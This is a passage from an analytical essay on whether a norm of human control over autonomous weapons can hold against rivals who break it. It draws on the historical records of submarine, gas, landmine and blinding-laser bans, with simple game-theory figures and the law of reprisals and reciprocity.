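| Germany breaks the submarine rule | Fits | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| The United States breaks it | Unclear | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Britain bombs cities | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Britain and Germany don't use gas | Fits | Partly fits | Fits | Fits |
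| Italy and Japan use gas | Fits | Fits | Untested | Partly fits |
| The United States doesn't gas Japanese troops | Partly fits | Doesn't fit | Untested | Fits |

Fear of retaliation deters a violator only if it has something to lose. The Royal Navy's surface ships cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas at the start of the war, so Germany had little to fear from British submarine attacks on merchant ships. In the repeated game, this raises P, the payoff when both sides break the rule, until it is close to R, the payoff when both keep it. With the numbers used earlier (T = 5, R = 3 and d = 0.8), raising P from 1 to 2.5 means that only certain discovery will deter cheating, and above 2.5 nothing will. Ethiopia couldn't punish Italy in kind either. The norm of human control would be similarly vulnerable in a war between a state with large numbers of autonomous weapons and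 one with none.

But fear of retaliation can't explain why Britain attacked Berlin while German bombers were in range of London, or why the two countries feared each other's gas more than firebombs, which killed far more people.

Low military value explains part of the restraint on gas. Masks and protective clothing made gas much less effective against a prepared army, and it slowed down the attacker too, which didn't suit Germany's fast armoured offensives. But Price and Tannenwald note that military establishments assessed gas favourably on many occasions, and Legro quotes the conclusion of British tests in December 1939 that it was a weapon of great value. The stigma against gas also discouraged armies from investing in making it more useful, so its low value was partly a result of the norm.

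Legro's own explanation is organisational culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. He tests it on seven British and German cases in which an accident could have led to escalation. Organisational culture correctly predicts all seven outcomes. The best of three rival theories, which holds that all military bureaucracies favour escalation, predicts only three. That is impressive, but Legro coded both the predictions and the outcomes, and in one of the seven cases a British submarine accidentally sank another, which broke no rule.

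Culture is also hard to distinguish from a sensible judgment of what works. Legro makes a good case that culture mattered in the Royal Navy, which neglected submarine attacks on trade even though its main expected enemy until the late 1930s was Japan, an island country that depended on shipping. But he says that the US Navy also neglected submarines between the wars, and it dropped the rule on its first day at war. American admirals had just seen much of their battleship fleet sunk or damaged, and they seem to have changed their views about submarines quickly. Culture may therefore protect a rule only until a service badly needs to break it.

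Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* gives the fullest account of stigma. Price and Tannenwald argue that the fear of retaliation was so strong because people had learned to see gas as a separate kind of weapon, so that any use would cross an obvious threshold. Luck played a large part. The delegates of 1899 banned gas shells before anyone had developed them, and thought the ban unimportant. In the 1920s the American and British chemical industries exaggerated the dangers of gas to win tariffs and preserve their countries' chemical warfare departments, which helped their opponents get gas banned. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state pushed through a total ban against the unanimous advice of an expert subcommittee. The treaty never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

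*Poison Weapons Taboo* reports that Michael Mandelbaum suggested the stigma comes from an evolved human aversion to toxic substances rather than from history, an idea that Price rejects. Campaigners against autonomous weapons can't count on the same reaction if Mandelbaum is right, because people have no inherited disgust for software. If Price is right, they can try to create a stigma, and developers who advertise how frightening their weapons are may help them.

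Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, also thinks that violations can strengthen a stigma. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, implying that no legitimate government would use it. Iraq had likewise refused for years to admit gassing Iranian troops. But denial is easier for a state with autonomous weapons, because a burned-out truck doesn't show whether a person chose to target it, whereas doctors can identify mustard gas burns. Such a state could go on praising human control in public while its drones picked their own targets, and the norm might then survive mostly in government statements.

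### Which case human control resembles

The submarine rule is the closest match to a norm of human control. It limited how navies could use a weapon they already had and valued, and obeying it made the weapon less effective. A captain could hide a violation by misreporting what he had seen. The rule also assumed that merchant ships were harmless, which stopped being true once Britain armed them. Human control likewise assumes that an operator can communicate with the weapon, which the enemy has a strong reason to prevent.

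This is a bad precedent for the norm, but a submarine that obeyed the rule took a much greater risk than a drone operator takes by approving a target. In nearly every attack, the submarine risked being destroyed and its whole crew killed. Terminal guidance or a fibre-optic cable can also often make up for jamming, whereas submarines had no equivalent way to obey the rule without giving up surprise. Human control should therefore be easier to sustain wherever an operator can see the target, and the submarine precedent should apply most closely to attacks beyond the reach of any link.

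City bombing is the better guide to how the norm might erode. Governments could expand their targets from a factory to a factory district to a whole city without announcing that they had dropped the rule. They could similarly let a single human approval cover one truck, then a column, then every vehicle in a valley. Unlike broader approvals, bombing left visible ruins, so the other side at least knew that the rule was failing.

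Gas is the case that supporters of the norm would most like to repeat. Two bitter enemies with large stocks of gas kept the rule against using it to the end, even as Germany collapsed. But "no gas" is a simple rule, and soldiers usually notice when someone breaks it. Gas also interfered with the way armies wanted to fight, whereas autonomous weapons may suit them very well, particularly if they are short of soldiers.

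## Bans on blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions since 1995

Britain and Germany kept the rule against gas partly because each feared the other's stocks. Three more recent bans have had less to support them. States banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995, anti-personnel mines in 1997, and, in 2008, cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. None of these treaties has a standing team of inspectors. The United States, Russia and China joined the laser ban but not the other two.

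The mine ban is the closest test of whether a norm can survive military competition with states that ignore it. Several members of the treaty border Russia, which never joined and has mined large parts of Ukraine. Russia might one day invade these members too.

### Why nobody fights with blinding lasers

In 1988 Sweden twice proposed banning the use of lasers as weapons against people, and failed both times. An American legal opinion, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in its casebook, took these failures as a sign that such a ban lacked international support. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a much narrower ban.

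The 1995 protocol covers only laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether or not they have other functions in combat. Armies can still use lasers to aim and measure distances, even if the lasers blind someone by accident. They can also use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, as US forces did in Iraq, or to kill them. The law professor Rebecca Crootof calls this distinction "morally bizarre" in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), but she thinks it explains the ban's success, because states knew exactly what they were giving up and had other ways to do the same job.

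Crootof wrote that no state had ever used a blinding laser in combat. Complying with the ban did mean giving up some military capability. In October 1996 the United States stopped developing the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser for disabling enemy optics. But the loss was small, and in the repeated game a very low chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating when the temptation is small. With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8, lowering the temptation payoff T from 5 to 3.2 lowers the required chance of discovery from 25% to 2.5% per period.

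In *Precedent for Preemption*, Human Rights Watch presented the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. According to Crootof, it conceded that blinding lasers would not have changed warfare much and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that this difference made a ban more urgent. A greater effect on warfare may make a ban more urgent, but it also makes one harder to keep. The laser protocol shows that a rule can last without inspectors when nobody badly wants to break it, so it doesn't test the objection, which assumes that breaking the rule brings a large advantage.

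Its drafting is still a useful guide. A human control norm could similarly cover only weapons that find and attack people without approval, and exempt missile defence and terminal guidance. Armies would then give up less and have less reason to cheat.

### A human control norm for one simple weapon

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or pulls a wire, and nobody decides at that moment whether the person is a soldier or a child. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* calls such mines the "dumbest, most indiscriminate, and autonomous weapons of all". The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans mines that the victim sets off but allows similar devices that a soldier watches and detonates by command, so it already requires a human decision for this one type of weapon.

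The Ottawa Treaty exists because its supporters gave up on negotiating by consensus. CCW talks had produced only modest limits on mines, because states that relied on them could block anything stronger. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months and sign a complete ban. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries did. They promised "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer the mines, to destroy their stocks within four years, and to clear mined land within ten.

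Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty have kept their promise to destroy their stocks of mines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual *Landmine Monitor*, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 current members say they have no stocks. Greece and Ukraine still have stocks they should have destroyed.

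### What changed outside the treaty

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that it needed mines in Korea. But Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the country made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

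American policy changed much more often than American behaviour:

| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama | No use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Commanders may use self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | No use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2025 | Trump | Commanders may use self-destructing mines anywhere |

In 2020 the White House cited military competition to justify loosening Obama's limits on landmines, claiming that they could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage during a conflict against our adversaries". American forces could then have used the mines for more than two years, but apparently didn't. Stigma may have restrained them. But minefields are also of limited use in the kind of wars the United States was fighting, against insurgents who rarely attacked in large formations, so American forces may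 have given up little by not using them.

Military competition doesn't explain the timing of these changes well. Biden restored the limits in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the policy has followed the party in the White House more closely than anything Russia or China did. Competition does explain the transfer to Ukraine, for which Biden made an exception to his own policy because an ally was losing ground to an enemy that used mines freely.

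The 2025 policy is permissive, but it still sets limits. The interim rules from the Department of War (2025), the administration's new name for the Pentagon, prohibit mines that stay live indefinitely, except for small numbers used in training. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it if self-destruction fails. The rules are in some respects stricter than the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which the United States has accepted. The Pentagon also argues repeatedly in the memo that the mines limit the risk to non-combatants, which it might not bother to do for a weapon without a stigma.

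*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) treats the 1996 protocol, which regulates mines without banning them, as a better model for autonomous weapons than the Ottawa treaty. The protocol has the advantage that major powers accepted it. But Russia was one of them, and it has still mined Ukraine so heavily that almost a quarter of the country may now be contaminated by mines and unexploded ordnance.

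Other holdouts have changed less than the United States. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea used anti-personnel mines in the latest reporting period, and that 15 states outside the treaty make them or reserve the right to. The United States may also have used mines again in March 2026. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes *Landmine Monitor*, which cites visual evidence that US forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa treaty doesn't cover, in or near populated areas of Iran.

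### Russia's neighbours leave

No state had left the Ottawa treaty before 2025. In March of that year, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawing, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. Each withdrawal took effect six months after the government gave notice, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records the dates.

| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Reported plans |
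|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None listed |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | To develop or acquire mines |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | To develop or acquire mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | To make one million mines, starting in 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | To buy almost 15 million mines, with production possible from late 2026 |

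Finland and Poland, which have the largest plans for mines, joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012. Poland alone plans to buy about a quarter as many mines as treaty members have destroyed. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Polish officials have raised the possibility of laying mines along the country's borders and exporting them to allies.

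All five governments cited the threat from Russia. Poland's reasoning was closest to the objection. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports that the Polish government argued that obeying humanitarian restrictions created a dangerous military asymmetry. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said there would be mines on Polish soil in any war, and the only question was whether they would all be Russian.

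She also claimed that Ukraine had slowed the 2022 invasion with almost three million anti-personnel mines. The figure is one politician's claim, but if it is right, Ukraine was breaking the treaty on a large scale more than three years before it announced a suspension.

Fear of invasion seems to have driven these exits more than Russia's disregard for the rule, so they don't fit neatly with the objection, which is about rivals who gain an advantage by breaking a rule. Poland wants mines mainly to slow down an invading army, and they would be just as useful for that if the invaders had never laid any. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014, yet for eleven years no neighbour left the treaty. A norm of human control could still face the same problem, because a frightened government short of soldiers might want autonomous weapons to resist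 an invasion, whether or not its enemy follows the norm.

Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. It argued that it needed every available means of defence against Russia. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined. Russia and Ukraine, also outside the convention, had used cluster munitions in the war, and the United States had been sending them to Ukraine since 2023.

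### A treaty that nobody can leave during a war

Ukraine couldn't leave the Ottawa treaty while at war, because under the withdrawal clause a state that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice ends remains a member until the conflict is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. It has since made and used new anti-personnel mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped from drones.

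The other members rejected the suspension at their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine didn't attend, declaring that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Legally, Ukraine is a member in breach of its obligations. The clause didn't prevent the breach, though it may make it easier for Ukraine to comply again after the war.

The clause may also have encouraged the other withdrawals. A government that thinks it might need mines in a future war has to leave the treaty in peacetime, because it will be too late once it is attacked. Poland and Finland may therefore have left earlier than they would have if the treaty allowed withdrawal during a war. But allowing that would have let Ukraine use mines legally when it was most tempted to.

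A similar clause in a human control treaty would probably matter less. Mines take years to order and make, but a state with suitable drones could stay in the treaty, keep the necessary software ready, and switch it on during the first night of a war.

Ukraine has openly set aside its treaty obligations on mines, but in mid-2026 its defence ministry still had a ban on fully autonomous operation. The ministry was free to drop that ban at any time. One likely reason for the difference is that Ukraine knows mines work but doesn't yet trust drones to choose targets. If so, the ministry may drop its ban when the software improves.

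### Did the mine ban fail?

The case that the mine ban failed is strongest on Russia's border. Seven members of the mine ban treaty, not counting Russia's ally Belarus, had a land border with Russia. Five have left, and Ukraine says it has suspended its membership. Of the seven, only Norway still accepts the treaty in full.

Defenders reply that nearly all the other members stayed. The treaty had 166 members before the exits and has 162 now, since five left and Lebanon joined. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, told The National that the withdrawals "do not define the treaty" and noted that Lebanon had joined during a conflict.

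Gabelnick is right that the exits haven't spread, at least so far. But most of the remaining members don't expect to be invaded, so they give up little by staying. If a rule's purpose is to restrain states under pressure, seven frontline states are better evidence of whether it works than 160 others, and six of the seven did not keep to it. The treaty is still doing well at keeping mines out of the rest of the world's armies.

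Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but we can't judge the mine ban by that total alone. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the ban, and the increase in Syria came largely from refugees returning to already contaminated land.

The states that left the treaty suffered very little political damage. In the final report of the December meeting, the members expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. The departing states' main military allies are in NATO, whose strongest member, the United States, is not a party to the treaty. Stigma deters a government only if it does more harm than the weapon does good, and a government that fears conquest will tolerate a lot of diplomatic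 criticism.

None of the five is on Human Rights Watch's list of states that have recently used mines. For now, they are acquiring a reserve capability. The Ottawa treaty prohibits possession as well as use, so a member that wants a reserve has to leave. If the treaty prohibited only use, Poland could have ordered the same 15 million mines and remained a member unless it laid them. Some of these states might then never have left, although the world would also have far more mines in storage. This supports a human control norm that limits use but lets states prepare, as Britain and Germany did with gas.

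### Why some limits hold

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare successful and failed weapons limits from ancient times to the present. They conclude that a limit must be both desirable and feasible to succeed. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value and how horrible it seems. Feasibility depends on clarity, the ability to comply, verification, and the number of states that must cooperate. Crootof combines her own list of factors with a similar one by Sean Watts, another law professor, for a total of twelve. In her view, only one of them, pressure from campaigners, favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

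Both lists are drawn from the history they are meant to explain. In hindsight, one can easily conclude that states gave up a weapon because it had little value, and twelve factors are a lot for so few bans. The lists are more useful for finding a proposed rule's weak points than for predicting whether it will succeed.

Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit, and report that Watts and Crootof also give it the most weight. Crootof calls autonomous weapons "uniquely effective" where a human couldn't survive or react in time. Remote control and an exemption for missile defence would cover many of those cases. A norm of human control would probably hamper armies most in attacks on mobile targets without a radio link to the weapon, and in some attacks by large numbers of drones.

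Gas and blinding lasers cause distinctively horrible injuries, but an explosive drone causes the same wounds whether a person or a machine chose the target. Crootof also argues that autonomous weapons can be used in ways that distinguish civilians from combatants. Opponents therefore have to rely on the danger to civilians, the risk of accidental escalation, and the feeling that a machine shouldn't decide to kill someone. The argument about civilians could weaken over time, because better target recognition could undermine a rule based on machines' mistakes. An essay in Just Security makes a similar criticism of the laser ban, arguing that better treatments for blindness may undermine its rationale.

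Scharre and Lamberth think simple rules such as "no gas" last longer because everyone can see where the line is. "Meaningful human control" is much less simple. A rule requiring a person to approve each target before the attack would be much clearer, as long as it also defined a target. Crootof notes that states haven't agreed on what separates the weapons they worry about from those already in wide use. The laser protocol avoided a similar problem by banning only lasers designed to blind, rather than laser weapons in general.

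Scharre and Lamberth blame the failure of the limits on submarines and bombing partly on how hard they were to obey in war. Jamming also makes a requirement for human control hard to obey. A rule could address this by specifying what a weapon must do when it loses contact, for example continue towards a target that a person has already approved, and otherwise abort. Armies could obey such a rule, though they would lose some attacks and some drones.

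Scharre and Lamberth argue that verifying a ban doesn't require formal inspections, as long as each side can find out enough about what the other is doing. A mine leaves fragments, a recognisable injury and often other mines nearby. Software leaves much less evidence, but hardware can provide some, as when specialists found V2U drones that had no means of contacting an operator. A rule requiring a working radio link on any drone able to search for its own targets might therefore be easier to check than a rule about software, though it wouldn't catch a state that fitted the radio and ignored it.

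A norm of human control has a better chance when fewer states need to accept it. Reducing the risk of two swarms setting each other off in the Pacific would mainly require persuading the United States and China. Keeping cheap drones under human control on every battlefield would require persuading dozens of governments, as well as armed groups that don't sign treaties.

Crootof's list also includes timing, because weapons are harder to ban once armed forces have integrated them. In 2015 she already counted this against a ban on autonomous weapons, since some were in service. Terminal guidance is now standard in Ukraine and Russia, but machine selection of targets seems to be rare, so a rule that allowed terminal guidance and restricted machine target selection would still take relatively little away from armed forces.

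Scharre and Lamberth also argue that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in wartime. The American record on mines is a partial exception. Insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq were already planting bombs wherever they could, so the United States had little reason to fear retaliation for laying mines, yet it almost never laid them. But no American government thought those wars threatened the country's survival. Poland's government does worry about its country's survival, and the promises of 162 other states not to use mines meant little to it because the one state whose army it feared had made no such promise.

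## What the law allows when the enemy breaks the rule

Under the older law of war, Poland might not have had to leave a treaty that Russia had never joined. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare applied only if every state in a war was a party to it. Lawyers call this a *si omnes* ("if all") clause. On a strict reading, the convention never applied during the First World War, because Serbia and several other belligerents hadn't ratified it.

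Modern humanitarian law, which governs how states fight, mostly no longer lets a state break a rule because its enemy has. But it protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded from retaliation much better than it protects soldiers in the field, who would be the main targets of autonomous weapons. Whether a state could legally drop human control after its enemy did would depend heavily on how negotiators worded the rule.

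### From bargains to duties

States that join any of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 promise in Article 1 to respect the convention "in all circumstances". An army therefore has to treat the prisoners it holds decently even if the enemy tortures the prisoners it takes.

If one state seriously breaches an ordinary treaty, such as a trade agreement, the other can usually suspend or end it under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 60(5) makes an exception for provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. The law professor Lindsay Moir explains in *Reserving the objectionable* (2024) that states can't suspend such treaties in response to a breach, because the treaties exist to benefit individuals rather than governments.

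Customary law binds states through general practice, even if they haven't signed a treaty. Under Rule 140 of the ICRC's study of customary law, the duty to respect humanitarian law "does not depend on reciprocity". Francesco Romani, who quotes the rule in the Lieber Institute's *Belligerent Reprisals Series* (2025), points out that governments often talk as if it did. In the spring of 2025, both Russia and Ukraine described attacks as "symmetrical responses" to what the other had done.

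According to the ICRC's casebook, reciprocity can still affect whether a treaty applies between two states, but not whether they must respect it once it applies. A state can therefore have no obligation towards an enemy that never joined the treaty, yet remain bound towards one that joined but violates it.

It is unclear whether Article 60(5) would cover a human control norm. A rule against letting machines decide to kill people looks like a protection for people, even if they are soldiers. But a rule meant to stop two swarms from starting a war by accident looks more like arms control, and a state whose rival broke it might claim the ordinary right to suspend it. Negotiators who want the exception to apply would do well to state in the treaty that the rule is meant to protect people.

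### Reprisals and whom they may still hit

A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act of war done to make an enemy stop its own violations. It differs from revenge, which need not have that aim, and from an embargo or other unfriendly act that is lawful in itself.

The British military manual, which Moir quotes, sets out strict conditions:

- The enemy must have committed a serious and obvious violation.
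- The victim must have tried other reasonable ways to stop it, and must give reasonable notice.
- The government must authorise the reprisal at the highest level and announce it publicly as a reprisal.
- The reprisal must hit only the enemy's personnel or property and be in proportion to the violation, though it needn't be of the same kind.
- It must stop when the enemy stops.

If the enemy expresses regret, promises not to repeat the violation and punishes those responsible, the victim has no right to a reprisal. In a civil war, neither side ever has that right, according to the customary rules that the Guide to Humanitarian Law reproduces.

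Few acts of retaliation would meet these conditions. In May 1995 Croatian Serb forces shelled Zagreb after a Croatian offensive. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected the argument that the shelling was a lawful reprisal, partly because peace negotiations were still going on.

States have also steadily reduced the list of permitted targets. They banned reprisals against prisoners of war in 1929, and against the wounded, medical staff and civilians in occupied territory in 1949. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, extended the bans to most of what remained:

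| Article of Additional Protocol I | What it protects from reprisals |
|---|---|
| 51(6) | Civilians |
| 52(1) | Civilian objects, such as homes |
| 53(c) | Historic monuments, works of art and places of worship |
| 54(4) | Objects that civilians need to survive |
| 55(2) | The natural environment |
| 56(4) | Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations |

None of these articles protects an enemy soldier who is still fighting. An army may already lawfully attack him, so an attack is a reprisal only if it uses an unlawful method or a prohibited weapon. Moir concludes that treaty law leaves room for both, unless the ban on the weapon applies "under any circumstances". The same would apply to autonomous weapons used against troops in reprisal.

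Britain joined Additional Protocol I in 1998 but tried to keep a right to take reprisals against civilians. Its reservation, printed in *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998*, covers Articles 51 to 55 and applies only if an enemy makes "serious and deliberate attacks" on civilians or objects protected by those articles and ignores a formal warning. The government told Parliament that reprisals would be a last resort and that Britain was reserving its right "to threaten reprisals" (Hansard, 1998). Moir argues that the reservation is invalid because it contradicts the purpose of the protocol, which is above all to protect civilians from attack.

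A related dispute is whether states that never joined the protocol, such as the United States, may take reprisals against civilians. In the Kupreškić case, the Yugoslav tribunal tried Bosnian Croats over a massacre of Muslim villagers. Its January 2000 judgment called such reprisals "absolutely inconsistent" with fundamental human rights and concluded that customary law bans them, a ban that would bind every state. Britain rejects this conclusion, and even the ICRC's study found it difficult to say that such a customary rule had already formed.

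The judges had a strong moral argument, since the victims of a reprisal are rarely the people who committed the original violation. Their argument about custom was weaker, because custom depends largely on what states do and accept, and some important military powers hadn't accepted this ban. The dispute is only about reprisals against civilians, so even if the judges were right, a state could still consider a reprisal against enemy troops.

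### Two ways to write a ban

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas, is the clearest example of a reciprocal rule. Its parties agreed "to be bound as between themselves". Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that this wording made the protocol a contract. A party owed nothing to a state that had not joined, and it could use gas in return if an enemy used it.

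Many governments made this explicit when they joined. According to an old list of parties reproduced by ProCon, the Soviet Union and Britain each made two reservations, one limiting the obligation to other parties and the other ending it towards any enemy that broke the rule or whose allies did. The protocol became what NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls a "no-first-use agreement". It also left states free to make and store gas, so they had the means to retaliate.

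By contrast, each party to the 1972 convention on biological weapons or the 1993 convention on chemical weapons promises "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaty prohibits, whatever anyone else does. Zanders notes that most states have since withdrawn their 1925 protocol reservations, which would contradict the newer promises. The Ottawa mine ban also uses the phrase "never under any circumstances."

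The Gas Protocol was conditional and prohibited only use, while the later conventions are unconditional and also prohibit possession. A human control treaty could instead unconditionally prohibit the use of autonomous weapons but let states keep them in reserve. But a state could never lawfully use that reserve while it remained in the treaty, so the reserve would deter an enemy only if the enemy expected the state to break the treaty or leave it.

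A third arrangement appears in the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980), under which states are discussing autonomous weapons. Article 7 covers wars in which some states have accepted one of the convention's protocols and others haven't. The states that have accepted it must still obey it towards each other, so a single outsider can't cancel the rule for everyone, as it could in 1907. They must also obey it towards an outsider that accepts and applies the protocol and notifies the United Nations. Otherwise, the protocol doesn't protect the outsider's troops.

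Under Article 7, therefore, a state that accepted a CCW protocol on human control wouldn't be bound by it in a war against a rival that stayed out, which answers part of the objection. Each protocol is optional, so a major power could allow one to be adopted by consensus and then decline to join it. But its soldiers would then lack the protocol's protection, which gives it some reason to join.

Article 7 doesn't cover a state that joins a protocol and then cheats, so what its opponent may do in response depends partly on the protocol's own wording. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits their use but contains no statement that the ban applies in all circumstances, so a state could at least argue that it allows reprisals against soldiers.

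### An attack by unsupervised drones

Suppose state A has accepted a rule that a person must approve every target. In one week, state B sends 200 drones against A's troops. The drones have no radio link and choose their own targets. A has similar drones in storage, with the software for choosing targets switched off.

Under any design, A may shoot down the drones, attack B's launch crews, depots and drone factories, and use its own drones with a human in the loop. It can also ask its allies for an embargo. The designs differ over whether A may switch on the software.

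| Design of the rule | If B has joined | If B has not joined |
|---|---|---|
| Like the Gas Protocol with both reservations | A may switch it on as soon as B breaks the rule | A was never bound towards B |
| CCW protocol without "under any circumstances" | A may switch it on only as a reprisal, or if it can lawfully suspend the protocol | A is not bound unless B accepts and applies the rule |
| "Never under any circumstances" | A may not switch it on | A may not switch it on |

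State A must still obey the rest of the law of war, including the duty to aim only at military targets, even where the table shows that the enemy's violation releases it from the human control rule. If its drones can't tell an army truck from a bus, it can't lawfully send them down a road that civilians use.

If B has joined a plainly worded CCW protocol, A's government has to meet the conditions for a reprisal. First it needs evidence that no person chose the targets. Captured drones without modems would help, as they did with Russia's V2U. A then has to protest, warn B and give it a chance to stop. A could probably reply with a few hundred drones, but 20,000 would be hard to defend as proportionate. Lawyers disagree about whether a reprisal should be proportionate to the original violation or to what it takes to end it, and Moir thinks both count.

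A's drones would also have to spare wounded soldiers, because the law prohibits reprisals against them. Software that attacks only moving tanks might do this well enough, but software that attacks anything shaped like a person would also attack the wounded. So even a lawful reprisal might not include the kind of drone that supporters of the norm fear most.

A lawful reprisal is also a weak deterrent. In the first game-theoretic table, B gets 5 per period by delegating alone, 3 if both states keep human control and 1 if both delegate. If A needs two periods to gather evidence and warn B, and B stops just before the reprisal starts, B gains an extra 2 in each period, or 4 in total, ignoring the discount for time. A can no longer lawfully retaliate because the violation has ended, so B keeps the whole gain.

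Under the Gas Protocol's design, B's first attack ends A's obligation towards B, and the usual reservation does not oblige A to resume it when B stops. If both states then delegate, B gets 1 instead of 3 in each later period, which wipes out its gain of 4 after two periods. This is much closer to the lasting retaliation that makes restraint stable in the models. Reprisals can make a long campaign of violations unprofitable, but they do little to deter a short one. B might still lose allies or face war crimes trials, but those are separate from A's right to retaliate.

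The objection is mostly about rivals that ignore the rule, and many of them may never join the treaty. Reprisals are even less useful against them, because a reprisal has to answer a violation and B doesn't violate a treaty it never accepted. B would break the law only if its drones broke some other rule, for example by attacking indiscriminately, or if human control had become customary law. Zanders reports that most countries and legal scholars think the ban on gas is customary law. A human control norm that several major powers rejected would have trouble gaining that status.

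An unconditional treaty would therefore leave A with no lawful way to reply in kind. A also couldn't withdraw quickly. Withdrawal from the mine ban can't take effect during a war, and Article 9 of the CCW requires a year's notice and has a similar wartime restriction.

Alliances complicate even the more permissive designs. Suppose B has joined a CCW protocol, its ally C hasn't, and both use the same model of tank. A may send autonomous drones against C's tanks but not B's, and software that identifies tanks by model can't distinguish between them. Unless the two armies fight in different places, A has to keep its weapons under human control against both or risk breaking the rule towards B. A could consider a reprisal against B if B itself broke the rule, but an attack by C wouldn't justify one. The Gas Protocol reservations avoid this problem more crudely, by releasing A from its promise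 to B if B's ally breaks the rule.

### Fragile duties or false accusations

Someone who accepts the objection could say that absolute duties make a norm fragile. A government that may not lawfully reply in kind when its enemy cheats has to accept the disadvantage, leave the treaty in advance or break it. Russia's neighbours left the mine ban in advance, and Ukraine broke it. If a government may reply in kind, it can stay in the treaty, and both sides can return to the rule later.

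The world wars seem to support this view, since Britain and Germany kept their reciprocal promise not to use gas against each other. But the same kind of promise did not protect Ethiopia and China from gas, and one successful case can't show whether the wording of the treaty or the nature of the weapon explains the restraint.

Combatants also still expect fairness in war, even though their legal duty to comply is unconditional, as Bryan Peeler, who has written a book on reciprocity in humanitarian law, observes in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die*. Romani argues that the law misunderstands what reprisals are for, because belligerents use them to punish, to restore equality with the enemy and to settle what a disputed rule means, as well as to enforce the law. If he's right, armies bound by a human control norm with no provision for equality would have to ignore something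 they care about a great deal.

The main objection to reciprocal rules is that they give governments an excuse to escalate. Moir describes the usual sequence. One state accuses another of a violation and takes a reprisal. The other denies the accusation, treats the reprisal as the first violation and responds with its own. Britain and Germany both justified their escalating bombing of cities as reprisals, and the V in Germany's V-weapons stood for *Vergeltung*, or retaliation. In the 1980s, Iran and Iraq each cited the other's attacks on cities to justify more of their own. The ICRC has also described how states in the First World War justified escalating chemical warfare as reprisals.

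This problem would probably be worse with autonomous weapons, because their use is hard to prove. Under a rule like the Gas Protocol, a state that wanted to delegate decisions to its weapons could accuse its enemy of having done so first, and outsiders would struggle to disprove the accusation. An unconditional rule gives the state no legal excuse, because even a true accusation wouldn't permit a reply in kind.

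Honest mistakes can also lead a state to abandon the rule, especially if its reservation covers the enemy's allies. Suppose A is fighting a coalition of ten states and, for each member, has a 5% chance each month of wrongly concluding that it has broken the rule. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40% a month. Under a reservation like those to the Gas Protocol, A would then consider itself free to use autonomous weapons against all ten.

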